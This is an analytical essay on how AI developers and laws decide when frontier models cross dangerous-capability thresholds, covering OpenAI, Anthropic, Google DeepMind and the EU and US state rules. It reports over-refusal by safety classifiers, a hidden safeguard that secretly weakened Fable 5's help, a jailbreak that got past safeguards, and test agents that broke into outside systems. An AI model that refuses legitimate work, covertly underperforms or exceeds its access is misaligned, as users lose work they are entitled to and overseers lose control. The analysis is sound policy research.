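The phrase "no definitive evidence" gives little indication of how likely OpenAI thought the danger was, since it would be true at 5 percent or at 80 percent. At 30 percent, safeguards are the better choice whenever a false negative is more than 2.3 times as bad as a false positive, so a decision that sounds very cautious may be justified even if a false negative is only a few times worse.

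The following month, OpenAI rated GPT-5 High in almost the same words. Ratings made under the rule-out standard tend to persist. Each new model is usually at least as capable as the last, so the same doubt applies to it, and only new evidence of safety would remove the rating. If the first rating was a false positive, later ones may be too.

### Tests that can only clear a model

For cyberattacks, OpenAI set a more explicit rule. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of important software flaws. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It matched each skill with a test and gave each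 test a warning level, which it called a "canary threshold".

OpenAI says a model must pass all three tests to be rated High, but passing them is not sufficient for that rating. OpenAI still applies the safeguards to a model that passes all three, because it has no other test that could rule out the danger.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, was the first to pass all three. OpenAI called its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, "very capable" but did not rate it High because it lacked the necessary consistency.

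| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking challenges | About the same | About the same |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Attack scenarios on a simulated network | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

Progress on the simulated network was substantial. In one scenario, the model worked out on its own that a server was running altered software, found a copy, took it apart and broke in. Earlier models had needed to be told the relevant memory addresses. But OpenAI pairs consistency with the web-application test. It ran 34 challenges three times each, so 87 and 90 percent differ by about three attempts in 102. Two equally good models would differ by that much in the same direction about a quarter of the time. If the consistency judgement rested on that test, chance could easily have determined which of the two models was rated High.

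OpenAI's rule is cautious about models that reach a canary threshold, but it clears models that score below it, even though OpenAI treats its scores as lower bounds on what a model can do. The rule works only if OpenAI's testers are nearly as good at drawing out a model's abilities as attackers will be.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026), while OpenAI said in its system card only that it couldn't rule this out. The safeguards were the same either way. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, and automated monitors that send suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. Rerouting suits an uncertain rating well, because a user flagged by mistake still gets an answer.

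### GPT-6 Astra, from suspicion to finding

OpenAI's level above High is called Critical. A model reaches it for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

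On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had met the threshold.

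In those 25 days, OpenAI resolved its doubts by collecting rule-in evidence. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but the flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In work led by experts, Astra also built an attack that escaped a hardened browser and executed commands on the computer running it, and another that took full control of a hardened operating system.

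This is the best argument in the record for acting on "cannot rule out". If OpenAI had waited for the stronger finding, it would have spent most of August developing a dangerous model under weaker controls. The case was also unusually easy to settle, because a computer can safely check in a laboratory whether an attack works, and biology has no similar test.

Even the September finding required some inference, since the definition refers to many critical systems and the published evidence concerned a browser engine, a browser and an operating system. The evidence available by November required less. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that the browser's maker rated as serious, and to help develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, of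 which 588 were previously unknown. OpenAI limited the model to vetted customers. All four standards lead to the same conclusion when results are this strong.

OpenAI strengthened Astra's refusals before release. Astra refused 91.5 percent of disallowed requests in tests that used tricks to get past its training, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set stricter limits on accounts it considered risky and gave only a small group of testers access to the advanced hacking abilities.

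### Alarms that go off early

A developer can rely less on "cannot rule out" judgments by acting at a lower test score. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without protections, and sets an alert threshold below each one. The alert is supposed to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests, so that the company can prepare a response. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one cyber level but not the level itself.

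The size of the margin depends on how fast models improve, how often the developer tests them and how much its tests may underestimate them. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a true score of 80 percent, scores rise by 3 points a month, and weak elicitation may lower measured scores by 10 points. A developer that tests every three months should set its alert threshold at 80 − 9 − 10 = 61 percent. If it tests every six months, the threshold should be 52 percent. The lower threshold will cause more false alarms, which is tolerable as long as an alert leads to planning and further tests rather than directly to restrictions.

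Anthropic's first policy also included a margin, as its tests were supposed to leave enough room for a sixfold increase in the scale of training. In October 2024, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish that margin and that no available technique could predict it with confidence. It had used observation and rough predictions instead. The new policy also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed elicitation. Better elicitation reduces the margin a developer needs, but a longer interval increases it.

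### When a danger can no longer be ruled out

The rule-out standard works well while models are clearly too weak to be dangerous. Once tests can no longer rule out danger in any new model, the developer has to choose between applying the safeguards to all of them and relying on judgement.

Anthropic faced unclear evidence about its threshold for automating AI research, which a model crosses when it can fully replace a junior researcher who works remotely. In February 2026, the company determined, mainly from a survey of its staff, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. But it acknowledged that ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

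Anthropic dealt with the uncertainty by making its decision about the threshold matter less. For a model above the threshold, its policy required the company to identify in writing the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already promised to write a similar document, a sabotage risk report, for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. These reports assess whether a model might undermine the people it works for. Anthropic published the one for Opus 4.6 without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. When a safeguard takes as little work as a report, applying it unnecessarily does little harm, so a developer may as well apply it to every model near the threshold.

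Later that month, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Its explanation of the new version describes a "zone of ambiguity" where a model may remain for a long time, with tests showing neither that it is safe nor that it is dangerous. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which estimate the combined risk from all its released models, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out detailed goals for its safety work. The policy still has capability thresholds, but crossing one is no longer the only trigger for action.

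A report on overall risk can take into account the strength of the safeguards and the number of users, which a yes-or-no threshold ignores, and it doesn't treat a model just under the threshold as harmless. But outsiders can't easily check whether a company kept a promise to weigh everything, as they can with a promise of the form "if the score passes 80 percent, we will do this". An April 2026 amendment partly addresses this by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

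The wording of thresholds still matters under the new system. In April, Anthropic clarified that its higher threshold for AI research refers to AI doubling the pace of progress in overall capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. This reading makes the threshold harder to meet, because progress also depends on computing power and may not double when researchers' output does. On 26 May, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying the new text better matched the threat it was worried about.

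The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out two weeks later. Anthropic treated the models as having reached CB-1, the lower of its chemical and biological thresholds, which covers help with known weapons. It judged that they had not reached CB-2, which covers novel weapons, although it also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It applied protective measures against both kinds of threat anyway. Public safety in this case depended less on the CB-2 judgment than on a decision that no threshold required. A careful company may act this way when the evidence is ambiguous, but a less careful one could reach the same judgment and do nothing.

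OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. When it introduced its 2025 framework, it explained that a Capabilities Report covers whether a model has crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report covers how well the protections work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November while the company was still changing its rules after the summer's incidents, puts more weight on the protections. A model needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before public release. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to. The company has also introduced safety cases and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour. It has held back GPT-6.1 Astra because meeting its standards required more time.

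Asking whether protections are sufficient puts the burden of proof on the developer, even when nobody knows the model's exact capability. The developer must still decide how confident it needs to be in its safeguards. A company that requires 95 percent confidence will release far fewer models than one that requires 60 percent, and OpenAI's post doesn't give a figure.

### Strong scores and reassuring verdicts

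A common complaint about these reports is that developers publish impressive scores, declare the model safe and never explain how the scores support that conclusion. In April 2025, OpenAI judged that its o3 model was close to the High threshold in biology but had not reached it. o3 matched or beat human experts on most of OpenAI's biology tests, and OpenAI didn't state what result would have changed its judgment. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not pose the equivalent danger because the model didn't "consistently or completely" get people through the hardest stages. The company published the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests, without expert scores for comparison.

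Some of the lines that developers publish are very hard or impossible to cross. In Anthropic's planning trial, an uplift of 5 (five times the average score of people without a model) or a gain of 80 percentage points would have indicated significant additional risk. But people without a model averaged 25 percent, so even perfect scores would have meant an uplift of 4 and a gain of 75 points. On the 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 did better than experts with doctorates about half the time, so it was roughly as good as they were. Anthropic described this as well below its line, although the capability threshold is supposed to be about helping undergraduates.

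Anthropic has an answer to part of this. It regarded its 2.8 threshold as conservative because a written plan is much easier to produce than a weapon, so a given uplift on paper probably means a smaller one in practice. It also keeps some biological thresholds and results secret because they could help attackers, although it shows the full assessment to its outside testers. Both points are fair and explain why the public can't verify the verdict, but they don't show that the verdict is right.

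The same difficulty applies to safeguards. The forum post *ChatGPT Agent* notes that OpenAI did not say clearly whether it had put its High-level security controls in place. The post argues that the standard is so vague that nobody outside the company could have disproved a claim to have met it.

Companies sometimes report their own failures. In its 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low. The delay hardly matters, but poor elicitation could make a dangerous model look harmless. Outsiders learned of both lapses only because Anthropic chose to publish them.

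A further criticism is that thresholds defined by a finished weapon tend to produce verdicts of "not crossed", even if everyone involved is honest. Each test covers only part of the process of making the weapon, so a developer needs good evidence about nearly every step to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, but can conclude that it hasn't by pointing to a single step that is missing or uncertain.

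A 2026 proposal would add warning levels below the final threshold. Each level would track a single bottleneck through something a developer can measure, such as how much faster novices finish a task with the model or how often an expert has to correct the model. The developer would commit in advance to the safeguards that each level triggers. Partial evidence would then count in favour of action, and a developer that didn't want to act would have to explain why.

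OpenAI's canary thresholds for cyberattacks are already close to this, except that a model has to cross all three before anything happens. Warning levels would have the usual weaknesses of proxies, and someone would have to choose the numbers. They would also produce more false positives, so the safeguards attached to the lowest levels should impose little burden. But they would have made a difference for Claude Sonnet 4, whose scores of 55 and 63.5 percent on the virology tasks fell in a zone where Anthropic had promised only to investigate further. Anthropic could have promised in advance to apply user checks or monitoring in that zone while it investigated.

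## What unneeded and missed safeguards have cost

Developers have run strong safeguards on widely used models since May 2025 and have measured some of the drawbacks. These measurements and the security incidents of 2026 are the only direct evidence on the loss ratio, and they provide much more information about one side of it than the other.

### What a safeguard costs to run

The best figures are for the classifiers that Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares two versions. The first cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent, but it raised computing costs by 23.7 percent and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38 percent of harmless queries. The second checks the model's internal activity, which takes very little computing, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. It adds about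 1 percent to computing costs, and in a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5 it refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries. The research paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, gives that figure as a share of all production traffic, so a few of the refusals may have been correct.

Other developers have cut costs in the same way. *Exstill* (2026) describes a system in which a cheap first check sends about 8 percent of traffic to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system does better than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. But according to *Exstill*, OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers have it use tools, and acknowledges that this takes significant computing power.

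### Who bears the cost

An average refusal rate doesn't show how unevenly refusals are distributed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version, reports that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in a standard test but 26 percent of those in a much harder one. If one harmless query in a hundred were an expert question of the harder kind, refusing 26 percent of them would add only 0.26 percentage points to the overall rate, which most users would never notice. The paper also reports that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes without letting more attacks through, so the problem may shrink.

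Security researchers have had a similar experience with Claude Fable 5, the version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model with stronger safeguards. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic said at the launch in June 2026 that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. But Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found in his first tests that his routine work on detecting and responding to attacks triggered fallbacks, according to an article reposted on longform.social. In *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI likewise expects its safeguards to affect only a small portion of traffic and concedes that they may occasionally flag legitimate defensive work, but it doesn't give a measured rate.

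In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a doctoral student in immunology also reports being limited in half of their work. That is one person's estimate, but tests by outside groups also find that safeguards obstruct legitimate research. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of models and the software around them, and found that they often refused routine research tasks and failed to recognise many concealed threats. LatchBio attributes both failures to refusals depending more on the wording of a request than on the biology, so a harmless task with alarming keywords gets blocked while a hazard hidden in a protein file gets through.

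The amount of legitimate work a safeguard blocks depends on its quality as well as its strictness. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked three Claude models to screen biological sequences for hazards and counted how often each refused.

| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

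Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 refused toxins at about the same rate, given the uncertainty in both figures, but Sonnet 5 refused almost six times as many harmless sequences. The task was to find the dangerous sequences, so the refusals also interfered with a safety check.

### Which costs belong to a false positive

All of these figures concern single requests, whereas a false positive of a trigger rule concerns a whole model. A classifier will block roughly the same harmless requests whether or not the model behind it is dangerous. Those blocked requests count as harm from a false positive of the trigger rule only if the model is below the capability threshold, since above it they are a side effect of needed protection.

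By that test, false positives didn't cause most of the documented problems. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, after its assessments found that the model could give significant uplift to someone developing a biological weapon. If that is right, the model needed safeguards, but *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) shows that they didn't need to be so broad. In August, the company retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent in its tests. If the new classifier protects as well as the old one, the old one's imprecision caused those extra fallbacks. Anthropic defends its decision to launch with the old classifier by saying that waiting for a better one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Fable 5 still hands over requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic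 admits that it isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

Anthropic applied the safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having determined whether the model needed them, so nobody outside the company can say whether the burden on users was necessary.

The closest thing to an unneeded safeguard was the United States' decision on 12 June 2026 to put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after Anthropic released them. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government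 standoff*, describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, and users lost the model for 19 days for little benefit. But this account comes from the company that lost the business. No capability test triggered the order, so the case isn't a false positive of an evaluation. The dispute was about whether the model's safeguards worked, not whether the underlying model was dangerous. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but flags more harmless coding requests than before, so users were still affected after the suspension ended.

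The harm from delayed access is harder to measure. Fortune reported that OpenAI at first held back full API access to GPT-5.3-Codex to prevent automated use at scale. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that when the government later allowed only a limited preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI complained that the process kept the best tools from cyber defenders, among others. Flaws that defenders would have found in those weeks may stay open to attackers, but nobody has counted them.

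### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that were taking a hacking test for OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its own models had broken into the systems of real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In neither case had the developers left out safeguards because an evaluation put the models below a threshold, so these incidents don't supply the missing evidence on the cost of a false negative.

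That doesn't seem to be what happened. The agents were being tested for hacking ability, and OpenAI had been applying its High safeguards for cyberattacks since GPT-5.3-Codex in February. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company's incidents happened in outside organisations' test environments. In response, Anthropic asked everyone who tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to best practices. In both cases, people failed to contain models they knew could hack. A more cautious reading of the test scores would not have helped, but requiring safeguards during testing as well as at release might have.

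However, OpenAI concluded only in August that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. If any of the agents in July were already at that level while OpenAI was containing them as High, the incident was partly a false negative at the higher threshold. The general facts of the case don't show whether any were.

### Why the record is lopsided

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* points out that most people who use AI for biology have legitimate reasons. Even an excellent filter will therefore block mostly harmless people. Suppose 1 biology request in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter blocks 95 percent of malicious requests and 0.05 percent of the rest. Only about 2 percent of the requests it blocks will be malicious. The other 98 percent will come from harmless users, who have reason to complain, and the developer has a commercial interest in listening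 to them.

When a filter stops an attacker, usually nobody finds out. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes how Anthropic cut off people whose work looked suspicious. A legitimate scientist could have asked many of the same questions, so it is hard to tell whether the block was a success or a mistake.

Missed dangers also stay hidden until one causes a disaster. Claude Sonnet 4, whose virology scores were unclear, may be such a danger.

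A record without catastrophes is weak evidence that the risk is low. If each release of a new model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, thirty releases would still pass without one 97 percent of the time. If a catastrophe is a million times as bad as a false positive, each of those releases would still have an expected loss equal to a thousand false positives. A developer that learned only from experience would relax its safeguards year after year, and each decision would seem right until a catastrophe happened.

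### Mistakes that can be undone

A developer can correct a false positive later, as Anthropic reserved the right to do with Opus 4. It can also correct some false negatives if it runs the model on its own computers. Anthropic took less than three weeks to block the technique Amazon had found. It couldn't have done this if the weights had been public, because anyone with a copy could have run the model without the classifiers.

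Publishing a model's weights can lower the probability of danger at which safeguards are justified, because the harm from missing safeguards continues after the developer discovers the mistake. Suppose that, compared with the correct decision, unneeded safeguards cause a loss of 1 unit a month and missing safeguards a loss of 10, and that the developer discovers either mistake after three months. If the model has stayed on the developer's computers, the losses are 3 and 30, so the ratio is 10 and safeguards are justified above a 9 percent probability of danger. If the developer has published the weights and the harm lasts five years, the loss from missing safeguards is 600, the ratio is 200, and the threshold falls to 0.5 percent. This assumes that withholding the weights causes no greater monthly loss than the other safeguards, and that the model stays equally useful to attackers for five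 years. Both assumptions are doubtful, but the ratio would still be 40 if the harm lasted only one year.

False positives aren't completely reversible either. A patient who dies before a delayed drug arrives doesn't benefit when the developer relaxes a filter.

Developers have relaxed safeguards for reasons other than finding a model harmless. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter because it had built a better one, but still considered the model dangerous. The US government lifted its export controls after reviewing new evidence on the jailbreak, but also after Anthropic had added a classifier. There seems to be no public case of a developer withdrawing safeguards because later tests put the model below the threshold, and the right to reverse a false positive is worth less if nobody uses it. One likely reason for not using it is that proving an old model harmless is expensive, and by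 the time anyone could finish, most customers would have moved to a newer model with the same safeguards.

### False alarms and trust

Gekker and colleagues worry that people who see repeated false alarms will stop believing evaluations. The cost rule makes this worse because it produces false alarms by design. With a loss ratio of 10, about 10 out of 11 models exactly at the 9 percent threshold will be harmless. A developer that announces each of them as dangerous will soon lose credibility. Announcing a 9 percent chance of danger is easier to defend, but the defence is probably too long for a headline.

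Whether trust has suffered is unclear, since most of the public anger in 2026 was about safeguards and not the tests behind them. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes one case, in which Fable 5 was designed to give less effective help with developing advanced AI models without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic made the safeguard visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the restriction altogether. Much of the anger came from the secrecy, which a developer can avoid however cautious its trigger rule is.

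The usual response to this worry is to make each error less harmful by using graded safeguards. Anthropic's newer classifier does this for single requests. Its first stage can flag many harmless exchanges because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes an OpenAI pilot that applies the same idea to users, giving them stronger hacking capabilities according to their identity and how far the company trusts them. Someone who gets a slightly weaker answer, or has to prove who they are, has less reason to resent a false alarm than someone who gets no answer.

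But schemes like these help some people more than others. Anthropic's 2025 exemptions were for vetted organisations it already had a relationship with. A student with a personal account, like the immunologist on OpenAI's forum, would not have qualified.

### What loss ratio the evidence supports

The loss ratio is the loss that safeguards prevent on a dangerous model, minus their cost, all divided by their cost. We can at least use the measured costs to work out what someone must believe about the harm to defend a given ratio. Suppose, using invented figures, that serving a model costs $1 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. Anthropic's first classifiers would then add $237 million a year in computing, and the newer ones about $10 million.

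| Chance per year that safeguards prevent a catastrophe, if the model is dangerous | Loss ratio, first classifiers | Loss ratio, newer classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Not worth applying | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 99 |
| 1 in 100 | 41 | 999 |

The evidence helps in choosing a column of the table but gives almost no help in choosing a row, so it doesn't support any particular range of loss ratios. Someone who accepts these invented figures could defend a ratio of 3 or 999. The table also leaves out the harm from refusing legitimate work. Including it would lower every ratio, possibly by a lot for a filter as broad as Fable 5's first one.

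The evidence supports different standards of proof for different safeguards. For the newer classifiers, the loss ratio would be 1 or less only if they had at most a 1 in 50,000 chance a year of preventing a catastrophe, even on a model known to be dangerous. Few people who take the threat seriously would put the chance that low, so it is hard to justify requiring proof that danger is more likely than not before switching on a filter with such small downsides. A developer or a government should want considerably stronger evidence before blocking nearly all biology queries or suspending a model for 19 days.

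## What laws and codes require, and who must prove what

A government could write a standard of evidence into law instead of leaving the choice to developers. The European Union and three American states now regulate the most capable AI models, but apparently none has set a tolerated error rate. Their laws differ in who must show what.

| Law or code | Status in late 2026 | Who must show what | Tolerated error rate |
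|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Applies to new general-purpose models since August 2025 | Above a compute line, the developer must show that its model poses no systemic risk | None |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | The developer must judge the risks acceptable, with a safety margin | None |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer must follow its own published framework | None |
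| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | As in California | Apparently none |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | As in California, and an outside auditor checks compliance | Apparently none |

### Europe's rebuttable presumption

The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes the Act as defining these models by the computing power used to train them, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

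A model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can try to rebut that presumption. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue that the model is an exception. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, a standard the Act doesn't quantify, the model keeps its classification.

A model is presumed to pose a systemic risk only if it is above the compute threshold. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold but has to justify doing so. Two equally capable models could therefore start from opposite presumptions because one took slightly more computing power to train. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers regard compute only as an initial filter, and that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. The models that a fixed threshold misses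 will therefore be more capable each year.

This crude trigger is easier to defend here than in a filter on biology questions, because a false positive requires a large company to test its model and manage the risks, which a careful company would do anyway.

The Code of Practice gives developers a way to show they comply with the Act. Those who sign its safety chapter commit to defining risk levels by what a model can do, and to going ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must leave a safety margin for uncertainties such as weak elicitation, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. The Code also treats adequate sample sizes and measurements of statistical significance and power as signs of a sound evaluation.

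The Code is closer to the rule-out standard, because a developer that waited for proof of danger at the 5 percent level would struggle to claim it had left any margin. But the Code doesn't set a significance level, a minimum power or the size of the margin, so one signatory could act 2 points below its threshold and another 20 points below, and both could say they had complied.

### Three American state laws

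California leaves the standard of evidence to developers. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer of such models must publish a framework if its annual revenue is above $500 million. The framework must describe how the developer defines its capability thresholds, tests for them and applies safeguards based on the results.

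The framework must address "catastrophic risk", defined as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a biological weapon is one kind of contribution that qualifies. Information doesn't count if people can get it in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model, so the definition resembles that of uplift. The statute doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as material.

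Under SB 53, a developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The state's attorney general has to prove the breach, not that the model was dangerous, so a company's legal risk depends heavily on what it promised. For example, Anthropic's clearance of Claude Sonnet 4 was hard to reconcile with the wording of its policy. If SB 53 had applied at the time, the attorney general could have taken the question to court. A company that had promised only to use good judgement would have faced much less legal risk.

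The law therefore gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. But a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can't loosen its promises quietly. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that honestly reports a dangerous model as safe after a reasonable test missed the danger hasn't broken that rule.

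New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments align the act with California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two laws now require identical frameworks and define catastrophic risk the same way.

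This alignment changed the wording on probability. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the New York bill had set a narrower standard for liability, requiring harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A 5 percent chance of disaster may well be foreseeable and material, but few people would call it probable. New York's financial regulator can also write rules under the act, so it may address evidence in more detail than the legislature did.

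Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. It is the first state to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). An early draft of California's bill also had annual audits, starting in 2030, but the final law doesn't. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor checks compliance with the act's requirements for frameworks. Such an audit can catch a company that ignores its own trigger rule, but probably not one whose rule was too lax from the start.

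### How the burden of proof changes the decision

In law, the burden of proof determines who loses if there isn't enough evidence, and the standard of proof determines how much is enough. The null hypothesis is that the model is below the capability threshold if an authority has to prove danger, and above it if the developer has to prove safety.

Suppose a law counted a doubling of novices' success as dangerous, and the only evidence was the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. That trial could neither establish nor exclude a doubling, so the model would get safeguards if the developer had the burden of proof but not if the authority did, just as it would if nobody had run the trial.

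When there is enough evidence to agree on a probability, the importance of the burden depends on the standard.

| How sure the party with the burden must be | If the authority must prove danger, safeguards apply when the chance of danger is above | If the developer must prove safety, safeguards apply unless the chance of danger is below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 95% | 95% | 5% |

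Under the civil standard in the top row, who has the burden of proof matters only when the evidence is exactly balanced. In the bottom row, a model with a 30 percent chance of being dangerous gets safeguards if the developer has the burden and none if the authority has it. A law that made authorities prove danger with 95 percent confidence would implicitly treat a false positive as 19 times as bad as a false negative. If developers instead had to prove safety with 95 percent confidence, the law would treat a false negative as 19 times as bad as a false positive.

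There is also a practical argument for putting the burden of proof on developers, since they have the model, the test logs and the staff. If missing evidence counts against them, they also have more reason to test, although they may choose tests that their model will pass.

SB 53 splits the burden of proof, but only in whistleblower disputes. An employee who sues over retaliation must first show, by a preponderance of the evidence (the civil standard), that reporting a danger contributed to the company's action. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing anyway. Courts don't attach an official percentage to this second standard, but it requires more than a preponderance and less than certainty.

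A law on dangerous capabilities could divide the burden of proof in a similar way. Outside testers would first have to produce some real sign of danger, such as evidence that the model gets novices past a step where they usually fail. The developer would then have to show convincingly that the model was below the threshold. Europe's presumption already has this structure, except that the first step is a measurement of computing power, which is much easier to obtain but is a much weaker indicator of danger.

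### Tests that would convince a sceptic

Some researchers think it is better to make the evidence so clear that it hardly matters who bears the burden of proof. Righetti (2024) argues in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* that a model probably can't help anyone make a weapon if it can't answer hard biology questions, but that answering them doesn't necessarily make it dangerous. As models improve, they pass the easy tests, and the results stop being informative.

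Righetti would therefore work backwards from a result that would persuade policymakers and the public. For example, a randomised trial could give non-experts, with or without AI, perhaps three months to complete a task comparable to making a bioweapon, and a large payment if they succeed. In a discussion of the post, someone asked what it would mean if the people without AI also succeeded. The reply was that this would be bad news, but safeguards on the model probably wouldn't reduce the danger.

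Such a test is attractive because people who disagree about AI can agree beforehand on what would change their minds. A government that restricts a popular product will also need evidence that is easier for the public to understand than a score on a virology quiz.

The best objection to this proposal is that convincing tests take a long time and may still miss the danger. Hong and colleagues would have needed more than four times as many participants to detect a doubling reliably. If a model goes without safeguards until a trial of that size succeeds, the public may have been using it for a year by then. The proposal is therefore a good way to design tests, but using it to decide when to apply safeguards is risky unless some are already in place during the trial.

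Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, has a similar idea but draws a more cautious conclusion. A "limit eval" is the hardest practical test of a dangerous ability, such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passes might still be harmless in the real world, but no remaining practical test could show this. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

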